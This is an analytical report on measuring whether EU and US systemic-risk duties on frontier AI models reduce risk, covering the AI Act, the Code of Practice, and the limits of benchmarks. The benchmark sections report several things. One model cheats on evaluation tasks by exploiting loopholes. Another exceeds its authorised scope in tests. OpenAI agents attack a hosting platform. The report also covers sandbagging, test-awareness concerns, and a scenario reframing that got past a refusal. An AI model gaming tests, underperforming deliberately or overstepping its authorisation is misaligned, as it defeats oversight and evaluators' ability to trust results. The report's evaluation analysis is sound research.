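# Measuring whether systemic-risk duties on frontier AI models reduce risk

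## What the duties require, and what counts as a reduction in risk

Systemic-risk duties are legal obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models. They require a company to identify how its model could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a biological attack, and to make that harm less likely or less severe. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024. California and New York have since passed narrower laws for the same kind of company. Legislators justify these laws by saying they lower risk, but regulators, companies and researchers have no shared method for measuring that risk, so whether the duties lower it, and by how much, is still an open question.

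### The models and the duties

The EU duties concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products by other companies. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the Union market, whether the provider is inside or outside the Union, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes.

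Most general-purpose models are not subject to the systemic-risk duties. The law identifies those that are mainly by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a guide for recognising a general-purpose model that generates language, images or video. Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.

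A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model in the class, with or without an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and can change the threshold as training methods become more efficient.

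The computation used to train a model is easy to count and tends to rise with capability, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the class that the duties cover shifts as those models improve. Comparing the risk from covered models in 2025 with the risk from covered models in 2027 will therefore mean comparing different models with different abilities.

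Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3(65) adds three conditions for a risk to be systemic. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider through the companies that build on its model to their customers. A fraudulent email that any small, free model could write is harmful, but it hardly meets the first condition. A regulator could therefore learn little about systemic risk in the legal sense from a fall in everyday misuse of AI.

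Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
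- to protect the model and the computers that hold it with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The article sets no maximum level of risk and requires no minimum reduction. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, did not change the four duties or the definitions they rely on.

### The procedure under the Code

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter expands the short text of Article 55 into ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Their core is a four-step procedure that a signatory must complete at least once before placing a model on the market.

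Consider a provider that is about to release a model with strong programming skills. It begins by identifying the systemic risks that the model could create. Four of them it has to examine in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, meaning that the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
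- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The provider also looks for other risks, such as risks to privacy, to the environment or from the concentration of power. It writes scenarios for each risk it identifies, such as a criminal group using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shut down several hospitals.

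Next, the provider analyzes the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records and forecasts, and then tests what the model can do when pushed (its capabilities) and what it tends to do unprompted (its propensities). It traces how a capability could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Samwald and colleagues left the form of the estimate open, so a provider may give a probability distribution, a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros, or a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

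The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote and justified beforehand. For the four specified risks, those criteria must include risk tiers, which are capability levels that trigger stated safeguards. The decision must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and restart the procedure.

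Lighter tests continue throughout the model's life, and the provider may have to repeat the full assessment after a serious incident or a material change to the model. It reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it must generally renew every six months for its most capable models. The report must include the provider's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model when fully elicited, meaning after testers have used tools, prompting and effort to bring out everything it can do.

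These requirements create a record that did not have to exist before. But the provider chooses the scenarios, estimation methods and acceptance criteria, within limits that the AI Office can question. In principle, two companies could estimate the same risk for similar models and reach opposite decisions, each in line with its own framework. Each signatory also judges the overall risk from its own model, and no measure in the chapter provides for adding up those risks across the industry.

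### Signatories and enforcement

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Fewer companies than this run the procedure just described, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide models with systemic risk, and many of the 21 do not work at that scale.

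Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that offer models for free download, are not on the list of signatories either. A provider that declines to sign must still comply with Article 55. It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission expects it to report how it intends to comply. Samwald and colleagues also wrote into the Code that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

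New models had to comply with the duties from 2 August 2025, and the deadline for models already on the market before that date is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

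These dates make a simple before-and-after comparison difficult, because the duties did not start to have all their effects on a single day. New models came under the duties a year before anyone could be fined for breaking them, and old models may still not be covered. Companies also knew the text of the Act from 2024 and could prepare for it.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, of September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that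 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The EU definition sets no numerical threshold for severity. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow the Californian text closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it creates an office to oversee them. Illinois' SB 315 concerns the same small group of developers. Neither the Californian nor the New York law sets a maximum level of risk.

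### Missing protocols and missing indicators

Article 55 requires evaluation by standardised protocols, but none existed for the risks legislators had in mind when they wrote it. Developers could choose among many tests of a model's knowledge of biology or skill at hacking. However, no standards body had specified which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, or what result should cause alarm.

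A harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, was supposed to close the gap later. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes such a standard. A provider that then follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a help with compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

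Work on standards has gone slowly even where it started first. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for recruitment or credit scoring. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the recitals of the Omnibus give the late standards as a reason. The EU did not postpone the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists two ways to demonstrate compliance with those duties, an adequate code or alternative adequate means, and does not include harmonised standards.

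The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risk. Both were published in 2023. A company could follow both standards and still have to devise its own test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen.

Samwald and colleagues set a standard that changes as the field advances, rather than a fixed protocol. Signatories must carry out evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, which it defines as what providers of these models accept as the best available way to assess and mitigate the risk. This is sensible, since a protocol from 2024 would by now be testing for abilities that every leading model has, but it makes results harder to compare. If two providers use different tests, or one provider replaces its tests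 between two models, the difference in results combines any difference in risk with the effect of using different tests.

Key performance indicators are missing too. These are numbers that an organisation commits itself to tracking, such as the share of safety reports filed on time. Articles 56(4) and 56(5) direct the AI Office to aim for codes that contain these indicators "as appropriate", and for regular reports in which participants measure their outcomes against them. The drafters dropped the indicators in the third draft of the Code, in March 2025, and the final chapter has none. Its nearest equivalent is a list of signs of a healthy risk culture, one being that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns.

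How much was lost by leaving out the indicators is debatable. A company that commits to a number has a reason to improve it whether or not what it is meant to measure improves, and an indicator that tracks whether reports are filed on time wouldn't measure harm. The words "as appropriate" also gave the drafters legal room to omit the indicators.

But the Act still requires the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, to evaluate regularly whether the codes achieve their objectives. Without indicators, it is unclear what they would evaluate. Samwald and colleagues stated that the Code's specific objectives are to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, to ensure that they comply, and to enable the AI Office to check that they do. Protection from harm appears only in the overarching objective, which the drafters took from Article 1 of the Act. The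 Commission could therefore find that the Code had met every specific objective without estimating risk.

### Three differences that share a name

Measuring a reduction in risk requires expressing risk as a quantity. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which suggests that the simplest measure is the product of the two for each scenario, summed over all scenarios.

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

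Here pᵢ is the probability that scenario i happens within a stated period, usually a year, and sᵢ is the harm it would do, in lives, euros or some other common unit. The total R is the expected harm. Suppose there are only two scenarios. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and would cause 100,000 units of harm, so it contributes 10 units. The other has an even chance per year and would cause 12 units, so it contributes 6, and R is 16. A safeguard that halves the probability of the common scenario reduces R by 3. One that halves the probability of the rare scenario reduces R by 5, although in almost every year nobody would notice the difference.

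The Act does not require risk to be calculated by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Multiplying treats a small, certain loss and a huge, very unlikely one as equal whenever the products match, while a government may well want to give extra weight to irreversible harm. Expected harm can be added and subtracted, unlike the verbal ratings that the Code permits. A provider that moves a risk from "critical" to "moderate" has reported an improvement, but nobody can tell whether it is larger or smaller than another company's move between the same two ratings.

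With a number in hand, "the duty reduced risk" can still refer to any of three subtractions.

Inherent risk is the risk from a model before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. The difference is the effect of the safeguards, which is close to what a provider reports to the AI Office when it compares the fully elicited model with the safeguarded one.

The change over time is the risk before a law minus the risk after it. Politicians and newspapers tend to mean this when they talk about a reduction in risk, and trend data are the most direct evidence of it.

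The attributable reduction is the risk there would have been without the law minus the risk with it at the same moment. It is the only one of the three that measures exactly what the law changed, but it is the hardest to obtain because nobody can observe the world without the law.

A hypothetical example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose the risk is 4 units in the year before a law takes effect and 5 units some years later, when models are much more capable. Suppose also that the later risk would have been 8 units without the law, and that the later models have an inherent risk of 12 units.

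| Comparison | Calculation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent minus residual risk | 12 − 5 | 7 |
| Before minus after the law | 4 − 5 | −1 |
| Without minus with the law | 8 − 5 | 3 |

Risk rose by 1 unit although the duty cut it by 3. An opponent would therefore be wrong to conclude from the rise that the law failed. A supporter who credits the law with all 7 units that safeguards removed would overstate its effect, because companies would have removed 4 of them (12 − 8) without any law, to protect their reputation or to avoid lawsuits.

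Measuring the effect of safeguards can also understate what a law does. If the duties lead a provider to abandon a dangerous model before release, the attributable reduction in risk could be large, yet there may be no released model to compare with and without safeguards. The same measure can overstate the law's effect when users move from a covered model to an uncovered one with weaker protection. The covered provider's figures improve while the harm moves to the uncovered model, and this shift is visible only in a total that includes both models.

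Uncertainty about the counterfactual risk makes the attributable reduction uncertain too. Suppose analysts know the present risk exactly but can only place the 8 in the example between 4 and 12. The attributable reduction then lies between −1 and 7, so they cannot tell whether the law reduced risk.

### What can be counted, and what has to follow from it

Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so every claim about it relies on measures of things people can count. Some of these measures are more directly related to the harm than others.

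A process measure records whether the provider took the required steps, such as writing its framework, running the tests and sending its report on time. Signatories already produce much of this evidence, because they must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework. An output measure records what the steps produced, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter. An outcome measure records what happened in the world, such as deaths, damage or successful attacks.

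Suppose a provider has a filter that blocks questions about making a toxin. The provider's monthly tests of the filter are a process, and the finding that 2 in 100 test questions got through is an output. The outcome is whether fewer people tried and managed to make the toxin. The tests and their results can't establish that, because the testers may have asked easier questions than a determined attacker would, or the attacker may have used another model. A provider's estimate of residual risk is also an output. It is a forecast of outcomes, and someone has to check it against what actually happens.

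The gravest harms are too rare for regulators to measure a reduction in risk by counting outcomes. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish the two risks, although the first is a hundred times the second. Outcome data can be more useful for cyberattacks and fraud, which happen all the time. For a pandemic that begins with a model's advice, regulators have to reason from outputs, and that reasoning may be wrong.

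The reasoning that leads from the duties to a reduction in harm depends on seven premises:

1. The tests measure something relevant to the risk.
2. The results of the tests support an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Safeguards lower that estimate, and keep it low when people try to defeat them.
4. The provider has good grounds for judging the remaining risk acceptable.
5. Outsiders with enough access and independence can check that judgement.
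6. Incidents and data on how people use the models agree with the estimate.
7. The improvement would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the law.

A false premise removes a reason to believe that risk fell, but risk may still have fallen. For example, the safeguards may stop attackers even if the tests measure the wrong thing. Researchers can also partly study the seventh premise on its own. They can compare what developers did before and after a duty applied to them, or what covered and uncovered developers did in the same months, to learn whether the law changed conduct even if they don't know how much harm it prevented.

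## What benchmarks and capability tests can measure

A provider tests its model before release to find out whether it could contribute to large-scale harm. The testers cannot stage the harm, so they give the model substitute tasks, such as answering exam questions about viruses or breaking into a practice network. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its score is evidence about risk only if the tasks resemble the dangerous activity in relevant ways and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

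### Three kinds of validity

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong et al., 2025) defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". An AI safety test can be valid in one respect but not in another.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the testers ran it. If a bug keeps a practice server from starting, a model that tries to break into the server will score zero because of the bug, regardless of its skill.

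A test result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model refused a one-sentence request to create an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. When the testers put the same request into an invented job at a political consultancy and attached a made-up meeting transcript, the model offered a plan. Anyone who had tried only the bare request would have been wrong about how the model behaves inside a product.

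Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmark questions about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against human intentions or values. Most of the questions they found came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still act against its users' intentions. Adding more such questions or scoring them more carefully wouldn't turn the exam into a measure of misalignment.

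### What the Code requires of an evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. Paskov, Berglund and Smith, fellows at the research institute RAND, had proposed these three criteria and a fourth in November 2024.

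According to the glossary, a provider might show internal validity by using large samples, repeating the test under varied conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. It might show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The glossary has no entry for construct validity. The nearest requirement is in Measure 3.2, where Samwald and colleagues wrote that methods must be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". A provider therefore has to justify its choice of test in general terms, but no provision specifically requires evidence that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

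The appendix requires a provider's elicitation to match the skill of the attackers in its own risk scenarios. If those attackers are professional hackers, the testers must be able to get as much out of the model as professional hackers could. The provider must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate, and enough time, which the appendix suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in its Model Report, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. All this applies to the full assessment before release, but the lighter tests that follow need not meet Appendix 3.

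### How well common benchmarks cover the Code's risks

Prandi and colleagues asked how much of this evidence a provider could get from existing benchmarks. They listed the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in public documents. From this list they chose five benchmarks whose questions might be relevant to the Code, leaving out pure coding and mathematics tests. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% came from BBQ, a test of social bias.

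The Code lists capabilities and propensities that can give rise to systemic risk, and the researchers used a version of the list with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. The final text has 14 and 10. It adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and it separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each question tested, and three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used Gemini to label the whole collection.

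It linked 104,640 questions to hallucination (the tendency to present false information as fact), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. It linked 31 questions to offensive cyber capabilities, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and 5 to autonomy. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion or conflict between AI systems. The paper's tables differ by up to about 3% on some of the larger counts, which doesn't affect the pattern.

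The Code does not match capabilities and propensities to its four specified risks, so Prandi and colleagues did this by expert judgement and added up the questions.

| Specified risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | Hallucination (104,640) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
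| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) |

The 88% for manipulation is far too high. Only 642 of those questions concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the others check whether a model answers exam questions correctly, which has little bearing on whether it could sway an election. The CBRN figure looks inflated as well. Nearly all the questions in its largest component come from Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini labelled 1,852 of 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. That is hard to believe of academic questions, and it suggests the labelling was less reliable in some categories than the overall kappa implies.

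The study covers only the general benchmarks that companies commonly cite. It shows that a provider could report excellent results on nearly 200,000 public questions and still have almost no evidence about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. It cannot show that developers leave these dangers untested, because it excluded SecureBio's biology tests, although the researchers' own survey had found them in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, and could not include confidential tests by outside evaluators.

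### The Systemic Risk Index

More specialised public tests exist. Emmerson and colleagues combined 19 of them in the Systemic Risk Index, which the organisation EuroSafeAI put online in September 2026. They linked each test to particular harms, and each harm to one of the Code's four specified risks. The index uses 1,188 items to score 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

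Each model first answers an item in its published form. Emmerson and colleagues leave this baseline out of the final score because the item may have been in the model's training data. They then perturb the item in four ways: rewording it, switching its tone between formal and casual, recasting the request in another form, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they use another model to write an agentic scenario around the item. The scenario gives the tested model a role, some documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task. The Llama 4 Maverick example came from this last condition.

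Two language models grade responses to items that have no fixed correct answer. They agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other, though the sample had fewer than 100 responses. A human also compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The share was only 67% for manipulation items. Rewriting made these items more varied but may have changed what a third of them measured.

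The website offers two ways to summarise the answers. The average view takes the mean of the perturbed and agentic results. The worst-case view takes a model's lowest score on each item across those conditions, then averages these. Every model scored between 14 and 37 points lower in the worst-case view than in the average view. Claude Sonnet 5 fell the least, from 87.9 to 73.1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, fell the most, from 72.4 to 35.8. The newer Gemma 4 31B had the same average score as Llama but scored 50.3 in the worst case.

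Some of this fall results from how the worst-case score is calculated. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, independently, in each of five conditions. Its average score is 90, but all five answers to an item are safe only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. The 31-point fall is not evidence of any particular weakness, and adding a sixth condition would lower the score further. The worst case is still more useful when an attacker can rephrase a request until it works, while the average is more relevant to accidents in ordinary use.

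Users can also choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's result on a general index of capability, and w is the weight given to capability, from 0 (only behaviour counts) to 1 (only capability counts). In an invented example, model A is capable and well behaved (s = 80, c = 50), while model B is weaker and easier to misuse (s = 60, c = 20).

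| Weight w | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | A |
| 0.25 | 71.1 | 64.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 63.2 | 69.3 | B |
| 1 | 50.0 | 80.0 | B |

The two models swap places in the ranking at a weight w of about 0.38. No test can determine the right weight, because choosing w means judging whether a weak model that complies with bad requests is worse than a strong one that usually refuses them. The score also isn't a measure of risk in the Act's sense, because it includes neither the probability of harm nor its severity.

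Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the website and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the displayed score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and participants reported their own understanding. Still, the result suggests that people may not understand the limits of a simple safety grade published by a regulator, particularly as this website was designed to make the limits of its scores visible.

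### One model, several results

A single test of a single model can also produce very different numbers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

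p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, b sets how steeply success declines, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half.

Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that a third calculation, which left those attempts out, gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, leaving them out also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

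Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to delegate work to Sol should count cheating as failure, because it would not get the work it asked for. Someone estimating the model's capability has less reason to, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. The cheating is also evidence about the risk of losing control of the model, but a time horizon does not record it.

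OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's internal reasoning between steps and compressed long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, and the standard run cost about $26,000.

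The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

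A provider faces the same choice of harness when it tests for hacking, a systemic risk that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. It needs to use the same harness for two models to compare them fairly, but the Code's rules on elicitation call for the harness that customers or attackers would use, which may differ between models. A provider that wants both a fair trend and a realistic estimate has to run the test twice.

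### Sources of error

Even when testers agree on the scoring and the harness, chance affects the result. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, this is 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With 17 questions, the number that Prandi and colleagues' classifier linked to CBRN capabilities, the interval at the same score would be almost 40 points wide. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Benchmark developers rarely choose them that way, so the uncertainty about a model's real-world abilities is larger.

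Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability, and on a safety test it may mean that the model has learned to refuse a familiar sentence. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI reported using data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4 in its technical report. The Systemic Risk Index allows a rough check, because a model that had memorised the published questions should do worse on reworded versions. Fourteen of the 18 models scored lower on the reworded versions, but the largest fall was 3.1 points, and the other four scored higher. Memorised wording seems to have had little effect on these results. However, this check can't detect whether a model has learned the substance of a question, so other kinds of contamination remain possible.

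A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, according to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his blog. Sol had scored 78.5%. A future model can at best tie with Astra on that test, even if it is much better at hacking. METR's tasks are nearly saturated too. The Decoder counted only five tasks of 16 hours or more among METR's 228, so an estimate of 70 or 270 hours relies mostly on extending the curve beyond the data. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the test's release in March 2026, so a test can be new in one Model Report and saturated by the next.

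Under-elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A tester might allow one attempt where an attacker would make several. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published methods with the Code's requirements. The practices it found included reporting success within five attempts, known as pass@5, and relaxing the limit on how much text a model may generate during a cyber test.

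Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the test settings under-elicited its abilities. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations roughly tripled the score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate the low score. A provider whose model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to look for a missing setting, because the low score makes the model easier to release.

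Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Samwald and colleagues require providers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Realistic scenarios are one defence, but their results are difficult to interpret. In the Systemic Risk Index, seven of the 18 models scored higher in the agentic scenarios than on the original items. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.8 to 90.7, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 to 51.5. Claude's higher score could mean that it is more careful when it has more context, or that it recognised an artificial situation containing an obvious temptation.

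A perfect result can also overstate how much a model has improved. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. It reported that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The difference probably reflects some real improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model that had merely learned to recognise such situations would also score zero. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, if they have access to it and if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

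### Work on common practice

Many of these errors, and some of their remedies, are familiar from other sciences. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from statistics, psychology, economics and biology for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains AILuminate, a shared benchmark of how chat models respond to hazardous prompts.

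Government institutes that test AI models work together in an international network, which renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its work could gain some legal weight in Europe, because the Code requires signatories to consider risk information from the network if the AI Office endorses it as a source.

Shared reporting rules would prevent mistakes such as the comparison between Astra and Sol, because every score would come with its harness, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. They would help less with choosing the tasks. Song and colleagues warn that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and call precise, repeatable measurement of AI risk an open area of research. Two laboratories can follow the same guide and get the same score, but both be wrong about what it means for a biological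 attack.

Publishing a test's questions makes the test easier to reproduce, but it also lets the questions leak into training data. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues list releasing the test data and code securely to the AI Office as one way to show reproducibility. This is a partial solution, because the regulator could repeat the test but other researchers would have to trust its account.

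### Ruling a risk out

Defenders of capability tests can accept all these criticisms and still argue that a crude test is sometimes enough. A model that cannot do an easy task required for a dangerous activity cannot carry out that activity. For example, a model that repeatedly fails to exploit a simple, well-known software flaw is very unlikely to shut down a hospital network on its own. Testers don't need to know how the score relates to the probability of harm, as long as the proxy task is clearly easier than the real one.

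METR used this kind of reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That interval is too wide for most purposes, but even 350 minutes is less than a working day, and automating AI research or surviving independently on the internet would presumably involve much longer projects. For this reason, and because the model's design and training included no critical changes, METR judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in those two respects.

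Failing a test rules out a risk only if the model really can't do the task. If it failed because the test harness was poor or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the tester would wrongly rule the risk out. Even if a model fails 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider must also test again when the model gets new tools, because they may make a task easy that was too hard before.

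The Code relies on this reasoning in one place. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The new model then needs no external evaluation for that risk. This works while the scores can still distinguish the models. On a saturated benchmark, a much more capable model would get the same score as its predecessor and meet the condition. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased, but whether it notices such an increase then depends largely on how hard it looks for other evidence.

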